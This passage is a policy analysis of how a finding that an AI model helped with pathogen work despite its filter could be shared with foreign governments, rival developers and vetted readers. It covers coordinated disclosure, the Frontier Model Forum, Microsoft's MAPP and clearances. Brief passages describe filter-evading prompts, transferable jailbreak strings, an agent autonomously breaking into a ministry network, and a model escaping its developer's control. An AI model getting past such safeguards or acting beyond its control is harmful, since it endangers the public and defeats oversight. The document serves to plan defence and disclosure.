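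In June, the G7, a group of large democracies, discussed a trusted-partner scheme for countries. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity between members and other countries. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that mid-sized countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. That advice applies to disclosures too. A treaty could oblige the US to share any finding above an agreed level of danger. It wouldn't lapse if a company changed its policy, though a president could still break it or withdraw.

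### China and the incident channel

The case for telling China anything is mostly self-interest. A pathogen released in either Wuhan or Chicago would reach the other city within days, and Chinese officials can act against a group in China when American officials can't. Secrecy about a model's abilities is also useful only for a short time. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If biological abilities follow a similar pattern, which is far from certain, China will soon have to deal with the same danger in its own models.

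Nobody should send the Chinese government the full version, since a state weapons programme could use its scores for each step. A narrower message describing the type of danger, the signs that someone is attempting it, and whom to call would provide most of the benefit.

The two governments now have somewhere to send such a message. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, along with a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network by itself, the US could use the channel to explain that this wasn't an attack. The pathogen finding is a test result rather than something that has already gone wrong, so it doesn't obviously belong there. Agreeing on what counts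 as an incident would be a useful early step. Thurnherr puts such definitions among the safest things to share, though she had friendly institutes in mind.

### Leaks, spies and trade secrets

The usual objection to foreign readers is that they will pass the document on. A ministry may share it with its intelligence service, its contractors and its own allies, and the EU has 27 member states with different security standards. Intelligence services deal with this by requiring recipients to get the originator's permission before sharing further. The rule works fairly well among close allies because a state that breaks it will receive less next time. It works less well with states that receive little and so have little to lose. In those cases, it is safer to split the file and give each government only its own part.

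Sharing the full version with foreign governments also raises the risk of espionage. Every copy is another target for foreign hackers, and friendly governments spy too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which used the Zero Energy results to warn British organisations, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help GCHQ attack as well as defend. The US may not mind that much, since it already exchanges such techniques with Britain, but it would object to giving most other countries the same help.

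Export law may matter more than either. US law defines controlled "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and showing it to a foreigner inside the US can count as an export. A table of test scores probably falls outside that definition, but instructions for disabling a model's safeguards might fall within it. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the Commerce Department's treatment of a model as a controlled item as novel, and notes that the department's claim over remote access departs from three advisory opinions that companies had relied on for years. A cautious developer might therefore withhold a report that it could legally send.

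Restricting a disclosure can make it harder to share with foreign governments. US export rules generally don't apply to published information, so a public summary can be sent anywhere, while the restricted version may need a licence. Other countries also apply export rules to text. In 2012, the Dutch government made a virologist get an export licence before publishing research on H5N1 bird flu. A government that wants its allies to read full versions could issue a general licence for disclosures to named foreign agencies, so that developers don't have to guess whether sharing is allowed.

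Developers also fear that a foreign government will use a report to help a company at home. French officials, for example, would like Mistral, a French developer, to catch up with its American rivals, and details of training data or unpublished test methods might help it. Confidentiality rules like Article 78 forbid officials from sharing such material, but a developer in California would find it hard to prove that they had. Leaving the material out of the government's copy protects the developer better. A health agency can prepare for an outbreak without knowing how a company trained its model, so commercial secrecy justifies editing the report but not withholding it entirely.

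### A warning that looks like a pretext

An excluded state may not believe the warning. In June the US treated two models as too dangerous for any foreigner to use without a licence, and two weeks later it let more than 100 American organisations use one of them. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington mainly wanted to keep the model for itself.

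Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that foreign governments accused the US of punishing its allies with the June ban. The European Commission called security a shared problem and warned against measures that discriminate against partners. In September, British officials worried that American AI companies were adopting the administration's protectionism.

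A state that can't see the evidence can't tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one. It might ignore a real danger, or it might believe the claims about the model's power, disbelieve those about safety, and hurry to build its own. American officials can answer that a model may be useful to them but dangerous if a hostile state had it, and that they would be foolish to give it away. That is probably true of Mythos, but it doesn't help the excluded state judge the warning.

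The sender can make a warning more credible by accepting some of the cost. If the US kept a dangerous model from American companies as well, foreigners would have less reason to suspect that the warning was meant to gain a trade advantage. The US could also share the trial's design and overall results, so that other governments could check both for obvious mistakes.

Another option is to let a third country read the full version and report whether it supports the warning. Britain's prime minister has offered his country as an honest broker on AI, and UK AISI has the expertise. Tokyo and Brussels would take its judgment seriously, but Beijing would be less convinced, since Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and reportedly had to lobby Washington to get its own access back. Singapore belongs to the institute network and gets on reasonably well with both the US and China,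 so China might find its report more convincing, but the US would have to trust Singapore with the full version.

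## The case for admitting other AI developers

A foreign government that believes the pathogen warning can prepare its hospitals, but the developer has to repair the model. If a rival's closed model has the same flaw, only the rival can fix it. If the first developer repairs its filter and tells nobody, someone who wants help with the pathogen can switch to a competitor's product that still has the flaw, so the repair protects the public very little until the competitors have made it too.

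Rival models often share flaws, because developers train them in similar ways on similar text. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety found seemingly meaningless strings of characters that made freely downloadable models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google. They rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude, so a developer can't tell whether its own model shares a rival's flaw without testing for it.

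Other developers can also judge the finding, since they employ people who run such trials. They are used to guarding valuable secrets, although their staff move between companies. However, they make poor watchdogs because they have a commercial reason to exaggerate a rival's failure, or to keep quiet about it if their own models fail in the same way.

### What a rival needs to repair its model

Some details of the pathogen finding would help a rival's safety team much more than they would help anyone else.

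| Detail | Use to a rival's safety team | What else it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The type of question that beat the filter | Shows where to test | Little, once developers have fixed their filters |
| The exact prompts | Let the team reproduce the failure and check the repair | A working attack on any model with the same flaw |
| Which step the model helped with, and the scores | Show which requests to block first | Which part of the work to hand to a model |
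| How the testers drew out the model's best performance | Lets the team test its own model as hard | A way to get the dangerous ability from other models |
| How the new filter works | Lets the team copy it | Some commercial advantage, and hints for evading it |
| The training data and methods behind the ability | Suggest what to leave out of training | How to build the ability, and much of the developer's commercial lead |

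Deciding whether to share the prompts is harder than deciding to share the type of question or withhold the training methods. A rival that never sees the prompts may fix something slightly different and believe it has fixed the flaw. A trusted third party could run the prompts against the rival's model and report how many got through. The rival could then ask for examples only if the results showed a problem.

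### Coordinated disclosure

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a third party of this kind after interviewing 66 experts. A dual-use capability is an ability that could cause serious harm but may also help defenders, such as finding flaws in software. The proposal is loosely based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the cybersecurity custom of reporting flaws privately before publishing them.

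The process has these steps:

1. A "finder" discovers the capability. This may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to the developer and to a central coordinator, preferably a government office. Developers would have a legal duty to report, while others could do so voluntarily with legal protection.
3. The coordinator checks what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is. It asks for no more detail than it needs to decide this.
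4. It passes serious reports to "defenders", meaning whoever can reduce the harm, and convenes a working group if necessary.
5. The defenders confirm the finding and respond, ideally before the public learns of it.

The coordinator chooses defenders by subject. The Department of Health and Human Services might receive a report about pathogens, and CISA would receive one about hacking. If a model seemed likely to escape its developer's control, the developer would be the main defender. Some dangers, such as a model that can copy itself, fall under no existing agency, so the coordinator would track those until it found a suitable one.

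Other AI companies can also be defenders, and one task after a disclosure is to check whether their models pose the same danger. But O'Brien and colleagues want to share the information only with people who need it, so a rival company would not be automatically entitled to the full version.

The paper sets no fixed delay between telling defenders and telling the public; the aim is to give defenders as much time as possible. It does propose deadlines for developers' reports, citing a US law that requires some companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Delaying publication helps only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A rival developer that hasn't been warned could easily put such a model on sale, which is a good reason to warn it early.

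In the paper's example, nobody warns rival developers. A developer finds during training that its model is very good at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws across several industries. A hostile state builds a similar model a year later, and its attacks have little effect. In practice, an American competitor might build one within a few months, before the repairs were finished.

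The comparison with cybersecurity only partly fits. A software flaw usually has one maker who can fix it, whereas several developers may each have to fix a dangerous capability in their own models. A closer comparison is a flaw in a shared software component, where the coordinator has to tell many companies at once and hope that none of them leaks it.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is cheap, but the office would also need AI expertise, strong security and independence from the companies. Independence may be the hardest of these to get, as the government's own testing centre has shown.

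### What Kolt and colleagues would send to rivals

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which governments would see everything. Other developers and independent experts would get information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not about how a developer builds and deploys its models. Several of the researchers, including Kolt, did the work at Google DeepMind, which would both send and receive reports.

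For cybersecurity, rival developers would see the results of security tests, reports of stolen models and evidence that a model could write malware, but only governments would receive the lists of training data, hardware and data centre locations. For biology, rivals would learn how well the model could explain how to obtain or make a dangerous pathogen, and how the developer tried to stop it from doing so, but only governments would learn what biological data went into training.

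This division of information is sensible for protecting trade secrets but less so for preventing misuse. The biological information that Kolt and colleagues would share with rivals includes details of fine-tuning (further training) and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Testers use both to draw out a model's best performance, so a detailed account could help a rival produce the dangerous ability as well as test for it. The researchers acknowledge that their categories overlap, and that a technique for making a model safer may also make it more capable.

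Under one proposed scheme, only developers that contribute information would receive any. Developers might also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Reports to rivals could leave out the developer's name to limit embarrassment, while governments would still see it. But there are so few leading developers that a rival could often guess the name from the type of test.

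### What developers and governments have adopted

The US government has moved away from both proposals in one respect. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report some test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has not created a coordinator for dangerous capabilities.

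European and Californian rules now require reports to officials but don't give rival developers a right to read those reports. Starting in 2027, California will publish anonymised summaries of its incident reports, which is a small step towards what Kolt and colleagues wanted. The state also protects some whistleblowers at AI companies, who had no such protection when O'Brien and colleagues wrote.

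Developers' written promises are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers in 2025 on 65 weighted criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes transparency towards outsiders, was 20%, though a company that copied the best existing promise on every point would have scored 75%. Sharing with peers and governments accounts for only a small part of these totals. The scores also measure written promises, so a company could share more or less than its score suggests.

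#### The Frontier Model Forum

The main arrangement for sharing between rivals is a private, voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 to exchange information about severe AI risks. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, six companies took part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

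The agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as ways of getting past a model's safeguards), threats (such as signs that a particular group is trying to break in), and "capabilities of concern" (such as help with biological weapons). The pathogen finding could therefore qualify. The Forum's three reporting tiers already include other developers among the trusted readers.

Recipients may use what they learn for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing their own models, improving their filters or planning for an incident. They can't use it just to make a better product. The Forum has also set up legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

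These limits should make companies more willing to share, because a developer that expects its rivals to pass on what it tells them will tell them very little. The June order against Anthropic apparently followed another company's warning to officials. But reporting a rival to the government isn't among the nine uses, so a member that learned another was about to release something dangerous might hesitate to warn anyone who could stop the release.

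The Frontier Model Forum claims that sharing in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gives no examples. Outsiders also don't know how often members shared information, whether one member contributed most of it, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. The Forum could publish these details without revealing any prompts. It plans to admit other developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

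#### GOLD EAGLE

The US government has built something like O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator, but for ordinary software flaws. The White House (2026) announced this clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July under Executive Order 14409. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with private companies. Advanced models find flaws so quickly that several teams may duplicate work on one flaw while a worse one is neglected.

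GOLD EAGLE collects reports of software flaws that AI has found, removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. It then sends selected reports to VINCE, an existing platform where researchers, software makers and coordinators discuss repairs. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that a centre at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE and has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. The centre is part of a federally funded research institute that generally can't compete with private companies, so companies have less reason to fear that it will exploit their secrets.

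GOLD EAGLE is voluntary and can't order anyone to fix a flaw. Its members may get some legal protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers liability, competition law, confidentiality and regulators' use of shared information, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. But the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and lawyers weren't sure that it covered everything GOLD EAGLE does.

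Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to name the companies involved, describing them only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. In *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), SC Media expected Anthropic to take part but noted that the administration hadn't specified which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. At the launch, there was also no published guidance on how a company could join or how officials would prioritize flaws.

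In August, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that security experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though the clearinghouse might help organisations decide what to repair first. It wouldn't handle the pathogen finding in any case, because it deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, not the dangers of the AI model itself.

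### Microsoft's experience with early warnings

Microsoft has shared details of security flaws in its software with other companies since 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). When Microsoft releases a security update for Windows, attackers study it to find the flaw it fixes, then attack computers whose owners haven't installed it. MAPP gives security companies the details shortly before the release, so their products can recognise an attack from the first day. Many members compete with Microsoft's security products, which makes MAPP a good precedent for sharing between rivals. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement, and companies that sell attack tools can't join.

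The clearest failure came in March 2012, when code that exploited a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website two or three days after Microsoft repaired the flaw. The code could crash a computer but not take it over. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own test data in the code. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, after finding that it had broken its nondisclosure agreement. Microsoft didn't say publicly whether DPTech had leaked the data deliberately.

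The evidence about 2025 is much weaker. That July, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into the systems of hundreds of organisations. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state.

A manager at Trend Micro, a MAPP member, told Reuters that members had received details of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempted attacks on 7 July, a day before it published its first fixes. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May, and the attackers could have found the flaws themselves or stolen the details from someone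 else.

In August Microsoft confirmed to Bloomberg that it had limited what some members received. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer get sample attack code, only a general written description when Microsoft published the fix. Chinese rules give companies 48 hours to report a flaw in their own products. Microsoft hadn't revealed what its investigation had found, so the change shows that it considered the risk too high but doesn't establish that a Chinese member was guilty.

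Microsoft kept MAPP running after both episodes, presumably because it thought early warnings still prevented more attacks than they caused. That judgement is harder to apply to the pathogen finding. MAPP members get the details when a fix is nearly ready, so a leak usually gives attackers a head start of days or weeks. If the scores for each step leaked, they would stay useful despite any later fix. Microsoft's compromise would still work, with trusted companies getting the prompts and others a description of the problem.

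### Competition law and free riders

Competitors who exchange confidential information may break competition law. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that fear of this, and of losing intellectual property, had limited sharing between AI companies. Exchanging prompts that get past a filter is unlikely to break the law, but exchanging prices or release dates might, as might agreeing to hold back a product.

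In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. Neither that statement nor the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 clearly covers the results of a biology trial, but companies can ask the Justice Department to review a sharing plan before they carry it out.

A finding could be so serious that every developer ought to delay its next release. An agreement between rivals to delay might be illegal, even if it saved lives. It would be safer for a government to ask each company to wait, but officials could do that only if they had read the finding too.

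Free riding is more a commercial problem than a legal one. Testing for dangerous capabilities is expensive, and a company that does little of it could save money by reading its rivals' results. The reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues propose would prevent this, but it would also deny warnings to the most careless developers, who may need them most. If one of them releases a model that helps with the pathogen, the public will suffer because that company spent too little on testing.

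It would be better to share warnings more widely than research. Every developer whose models could have the flaw would get a short warning describing the type of question and the danger. Only developers that contributed findings would get the test methods and the details of other companies' filters. A start-up with no findings yet could qualify by promising to report any it made.

### Who gets left out

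Critics also fear that disclosures will be shared only among the largest companies. These companies would learn about flaws and repair them before their competitors, then advertise their models as safer. They might also use their shared knowledge to persuade regulators to adopt standards that only they could meet.

Staff at Comcast, the American telecoms company, make a related argument about early access to powerful models in a paper for Aspen Digital. They argue that developers who privately choose who gets a model first can distort competition and may overlook parts of the country's critical infrastructure. Excluded companies can't tell whether they were left out because of risk, relevance or relationships. Comcast presumably wants early access too, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The paper proposes publishing who is eligible, how to apply, what members must do, who coordinates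 access and what happens to those who break the rules. The Forum and GOLD EAGLE could publish the same information without revealing any dangerous details.

Supporters of a small group reply that each extra company makes a leak more likely, and that the Forum's pilot included some of the developers most likely to discover a new danger first. This was a fair reason to start with six companies, but it becomes weaker as others catch up. The six did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

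Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't recall copies after a release, and users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Learning which prompts beat a filter therefore does these developers little good after a release. Before a release, a warning may be more valuable to them than to anyone else, because that is their last chance to remove the dangerous ability or keep the model private. The coordinator should warn them early, even if it sends them fewer details.

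Chinese developers make several of the strongest open-weight models, so excluding them would leave a large gap. But an American company can't assume that a Chinese rival would keep a report from its government, and export rules might also forbid sending the most sensitive details. Microsoft's rule for members that must report to their governments would be a reasonable starting point. Under it, Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, could learn that a certain type of biology question gets past common filters and test its own model, without receiving the prompts or scores.

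## Whether clearances, nondisclosure agreements and vetting can protect a larger group

Rival developers, foreign ministries and university biologists could each use part of the pathogen finding, but any of them might leak it. A simple calculation shows why cautious officials want a short list of readers. Its figures are illustrative, because nobody has a good estimate of how often such readers leak.

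Suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file in any year, and one reader's leak doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that all *n* readers keep the secret for a year is then 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Readers | Chance of a leak within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 200 | 63% | 99% |

On these numbers, nobody should show 200 people the scores for each step. But the calculation assumes that readers are identical and unconnected, which real readers are not. If all 200 read the file on one server, and the only danger were a break-in there, the chance of a leak would be 0.5% for the whole group, the same as for each reader. Adding readers may also make each one a little less careful, because a leaker is harder to trace among 200 people than among 20.

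Institutions also differ in how well they protect files. Suppose 190 of the readers work at places with good security and each have a 0.1% chance of leaking, while the other ten keep the file on old laptops and each have an 8% chance. The average is still about 0.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is still about 64%. Identifying and removing those ten would cut it to 17%, a much larger reduction than removing ten readers at random would give.

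Most readers also need only part of the file. If 20 of the 200 get the scores and the other 180 get only the trial's design and overall result, the chance that the scores leak falls back to 9.5%. Some of that other information will probably leak, but it wouldn't help an attacker much.

### Security clearances

A researcher needs a federal agency or an approved contractor to sponsor her for an American security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs most of the government's background investigations. According to its *FAQs*, a contractor may sponsor someone it hasn't yet hired only if it has promised her the job in writing, she has accepted, and she will start within 30 days of approval.

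A company needs its own clearance to handle classified papers. It can't nominate itself, as the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains, and its sponsor must show that a specific contract requires the access. A nonprofit such as METR might therefore have to take government work before it could read a classified finding, which would make it awkward to criticise the agency that gave it the work.

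The researcher fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check her answers. They may examine her finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and any criminal record, and interview her neighbours and friends, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, an essay by a former intelligence official. Adjudicators then decide whether she is an acceptable risk. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, describes these decisions as often opaque and hard to challenge, and notes that in *Navy v. Egan* the Supreme Court limited judges' role in them.

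The government's discretion to revoke clearances matters for a reader who is supposed to be independent. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. A cleared biologist who called an official summary misleading would have to consider that she could lose her clearance too.

A cleared reader must also have a need to know. The White House's *Executive Order 12968* defines this as a finding, by someone who already holds the information, that the reader requires it for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". Helping a health agency prepare for a pathogen described in the disclosure would qualify. Checking on the public's behalf whether the agency had described the risk honestly probably would not, unless the agency asked the reader to do so, which means the rule keeps out critics as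 well as idle readers.

#### Time, citizenship and lifelong duties

Security clearances are slow to obtain. ClearanceJobs reports that an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee now takes 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency used to emphasise figures for its fastest cases, so these averages can't be compared directly with its older figures to show how much the wait has changed. The Government Accountability Office earlier found that even the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases averaged 206 days as of early 2025, against a goal of 114.

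According to the government's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a quarterly progress report, DCSA cut its backlog by 56% during 2025, to about 117,000 cases. Demand for new investigations began to rise in February 2026. Officials can grant interim access while an investigation continues, but people then get access before the investigation has determined whether they can be trusted.

Foreigners can't normally get an American clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* describes the exception, a Limited Access Authorization for someone with a rare skill that the government urgently needs and can't find among people it has already cleared. The best specialist on an unusual pathogen might qualify, but many researchers who test AI models would not.

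Those who do get access take on duties that last for life. Everyone with access to classified information signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government. The agreement lets the government respond to a breach with civil or administrative action, according to a briefing posted by The Black Vault. People who see the most sensitive intelligence must also submit related writing for official review before they publish it, even decades after they leave. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without that review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained any secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it.

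This is a heavy burden for a university biologist, because she may work on the same pathogen for another thirty years. With each later paper, she could face questions about whether an idea came from her laboratory or from the file.

Clearances screen out some risky people and deter others from leaking, but they don't stop every leak. Jack Teixeira, an airman with a Top Secret clearance, posted military secrets to an online chat group and got 15 years in prison in 2024. In a worse case, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, whom the government trusted to research anthrax at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

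### Nondisclosure agreements

An NDA takes days or weeks to arrange, and a developer can offer one to a citizen of any country, subject to export rules. How well it works depends almost entirely on its terms.

A nondisclosure agreement should list the specific information it protects. In the pathogen case, a sensible contract would forbid the reader to reveal the prompts, the scores for each step and the details of the filter. A contract that covers "all information received" would also stop her from saying that the trial had only a handful of participants, a fact that would not help an attacker. Standard contracts exempt what the reader already knew, what is already public and what she works out independently. Without those exemptions, a biologist could lose the right to discuss her own field.

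Many commercial NDAs expire after a few years. That suits business plans and would suit prompts that a developer has since blocked, but a recipe for a pathogen is just as dangerous after five years. The contract could set a different period for each part of the file. It should let the reader discuss the developer's conduct, such as when it learned of the problem, well before she can discuss the biology.

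The usual remedies for breaching a nondisclosure agreement, damages and a court order to stop the disclosure, don't suit this kind of secret well. Damages compensate the developer for its own loss, but most of the people harmed by a leaked pathogen finding would not be parties to the contract, and few academics could pay much. A court order is useless once the text is online. Losing access and reputation is probably a stronger deterrent, as when Microsoft expelled a member of its early-warning programme. That deters an evaluator who wants to be invited back, but not somebody planning a single dramatic leak.

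Most developers will want to check a review before the reader publishes it. The contract can limit this check to listed secrets and set a deadline, such as ten working days, after which the reader may publish. It can also send disputes to an arbitrator both sides accept. Without those limits, the check easily turns into a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's reviews.

Some contracts go beyond confidentiality and forbid criticism. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former staff from the promises. An outside reviewer who hopes for more work from a company could face similar pressure.

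#### Exceptions for reporting

US law already overrides some NDAs. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. But understating a risk is not always illegal. California's SB 53 helps because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A reader who finds that the public summary contradicts the full version would have a possible violation to report.

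Protection from retaliation is less consistent. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover certain employees, so they probably don't protect an outside reviewer. European whistleblower rules also cover contractors and the self-employed. In the US, an NDA could fill this gap with a clause that lets the reviewer take the unredacted file to a named regulator or testing institute at any time, for any safety concern, without telling the developer. Developers would have little security reason to refuse, because the file would stay among people who can protect it.

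### Vetting under the Digital Services Act

An NDA leaves the choice of reader to the developer. The European Union has tried a different method for social media and search. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" obtain internal data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, in order to study systemic risks such as threats to elections or to children's health. A national regulator does the vetting. An applicant must:

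- belong to a research organisation, which can be a nonprofit as well as a university
- be independent of commercial interests, and disclose who funds the research
- show that she can keep the data secure and confidential
- explain why she needs this data, for this long, to study the risk in question
- promise to publish the results free of charge.

The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the final decision within 80 working days, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes by arguing that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. The regulator rules on that objection, and can also require the researcher to sign an NDA or work inside a secure computing environment.

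Most of this would transfer well to AI disclosures. The criteria are public, they don't mention citizenship, and the company can object but doesn't make the final decision. The promise to publish would need to change so that the biologist publishes her judgement of the finding but keeps the scores confidential.

The scheme opened on 29 October 2025, and its first year has produced more evidence about delay and corporate resistance than about leaks. Someone who applied on the opening day could have waited until late February 2026 for the regulator's decision, and only then would the platform have seen the request. Many large platforms have their European base in Dublin, so a single Irish regulator handles much of the work.

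The clearest early evidence comes from the simpler part of Article 40 that covers public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Companies that resist sharing public posts will probably also resist sharing a file about a pathogen, so a right of access needs a regulator willing to impose fines. These cases don't show whether vetted researchers can keep a dangerous secret, because the scheme mainly protects personal data and trade secrets.

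### Supervised reading rooms

A reading room lets someone see a document without taking it away. The US Census Bureau and its partners run strict ones for economists and other social scientists. Researchers pass a background check and swear an oath, then work on confidential records in locked rooms at universities and Federal Reserve banks. Staff check every table of results before it leaves. A researcher who reveals confidential data can get five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Foreigners can qualify if they have lived in the US for three of the previous five years, so the government can evidently apply heavy penalties to outsiders without giving them security clearances.

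Germany opened a reading room in February 2016 where members of parliament could see the draft of TTIP, a trade agreement between the EU and the US. They could read for two hours at a time, under supervision and without their phones. Three months later Greenpeace published 248 pages of the negotiating texts. The leak shows that a guarded room protects very little while other copies circulate. It doesn't show that the room itself failed, because many officials had their own copies and Greenpeace did not name its source.

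Reading rooms also protect long documents better than short ones. A visitor can't memorise 300 prompts or a dataset, but she can easily remember which step of making the pathogen the model helped with, and that may be the most valuable information in the file. A developer could let visitors read the trial's design, statistics and transcripts in the room, and leave the name of that step out of most visitors' copies.

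The drawback of a guarded reading room is that a reader works slowly and alone. METR's reviewers learned a lot by questioning Anthropic's staff over several weeks, and a two-hour supervised visit can't replace that. A good reading room would allow repeat visits, notes that stay on site, and calls to the people who ran the trial.

### JASON and other cleared scientists

Governments can also clear a group of outside scientists in advance and consult them when a question arises. The best-known American example is JASON, which began in 1960. Its members are mostly university professors who hold clearances and spend part of each summer on technical questions from federal agencies. They keep their academic jobs, so their careers don't depend on the agencies they advise.

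JASON chooses its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding the group after it refused to admit people whom DARPA had picked, and another Pentagon office took over the funding. The Defense Department ended JASON's contract in 2019, and the National Nuclear Security Administration replaced it as sponsor. The group has survived because it had more than one possible customer, and a similar panel for AI would also need more than one.

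JASON has sometimes told its sponsors things they may not have wanted to hear. In 2009, during an argument over whether the US needed new nuclear warheads, it found that existing ones could last for decades more with programmes like those already under way. The full report was secret, but the government released an unclassified summary, which it didn't have to do because the sponsor normally decides what becomes public.

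A standing group of this kind could give a second opinion on the pathogen finding within days. But long secrecy can isolate its members. The National Academies described the small number of cleared nuclear weapons scientists as having become, in effect, "a closed society". Part-time membership reduces that danger, as would replacing a few members every year.

### How the methods compare

The first two admission times below assume that no backlog or dispute gets in the way.

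| Method | Who is shut out | What a breach costs the reader | How long admission takes | Whether the reader may publicly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Most foreigners, and anyone without a sponsor | The clearance, often the job, and possibly prison | About 6.5 months for Secret and 8 for Top Secret | Yes, but without revealing secrets, and often only after official review |
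| NDA | Anyone the developer doesn't invite | A lawsuit and future access | Days to weeks | Depends on the contract |
| Vetting on the Article 40 model | People outside research organisations or with commercial ties | Vetted status, plus any penalty in an accompanying contract | About four months before the company gets the request | Yes, and they must publish results |
| Supervised reading room | People who can't travel to it or fail its checks | Anything from expulsion to prison, depending on the rules | Hours for approved readers, often months for new ones | Depends on the rules, and they can't take the evidence away |
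| Standing cleared group | Most foreigners, and anyone the group doesn't choose | The same as for a clearance | Days for existing members | Usually only if the sponsor releases the report |

The methods with the heaviest penalties are mostly the slowest, and they give the government the most control over what a reader says afterwards. But developers and governments can combine different methods. A regulator could vet 50 people in advance under published criteria and have them sign a narrow NDA. When a finding arrived, it could call in the five with the right expertise and show them the file in a supervised room. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar limits for outside evaluators, with access that covers only what they need and ends on a fixed date. Readers would then need clearances only for the classified parts, such as intelligence about who might be trying to make the pathogen.

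This would lower the risk for each reader and let only a few people read any one file, though nobody has tried it on an AI finding. Biologists once tried to set up a restricted tier in a hurry.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011–12

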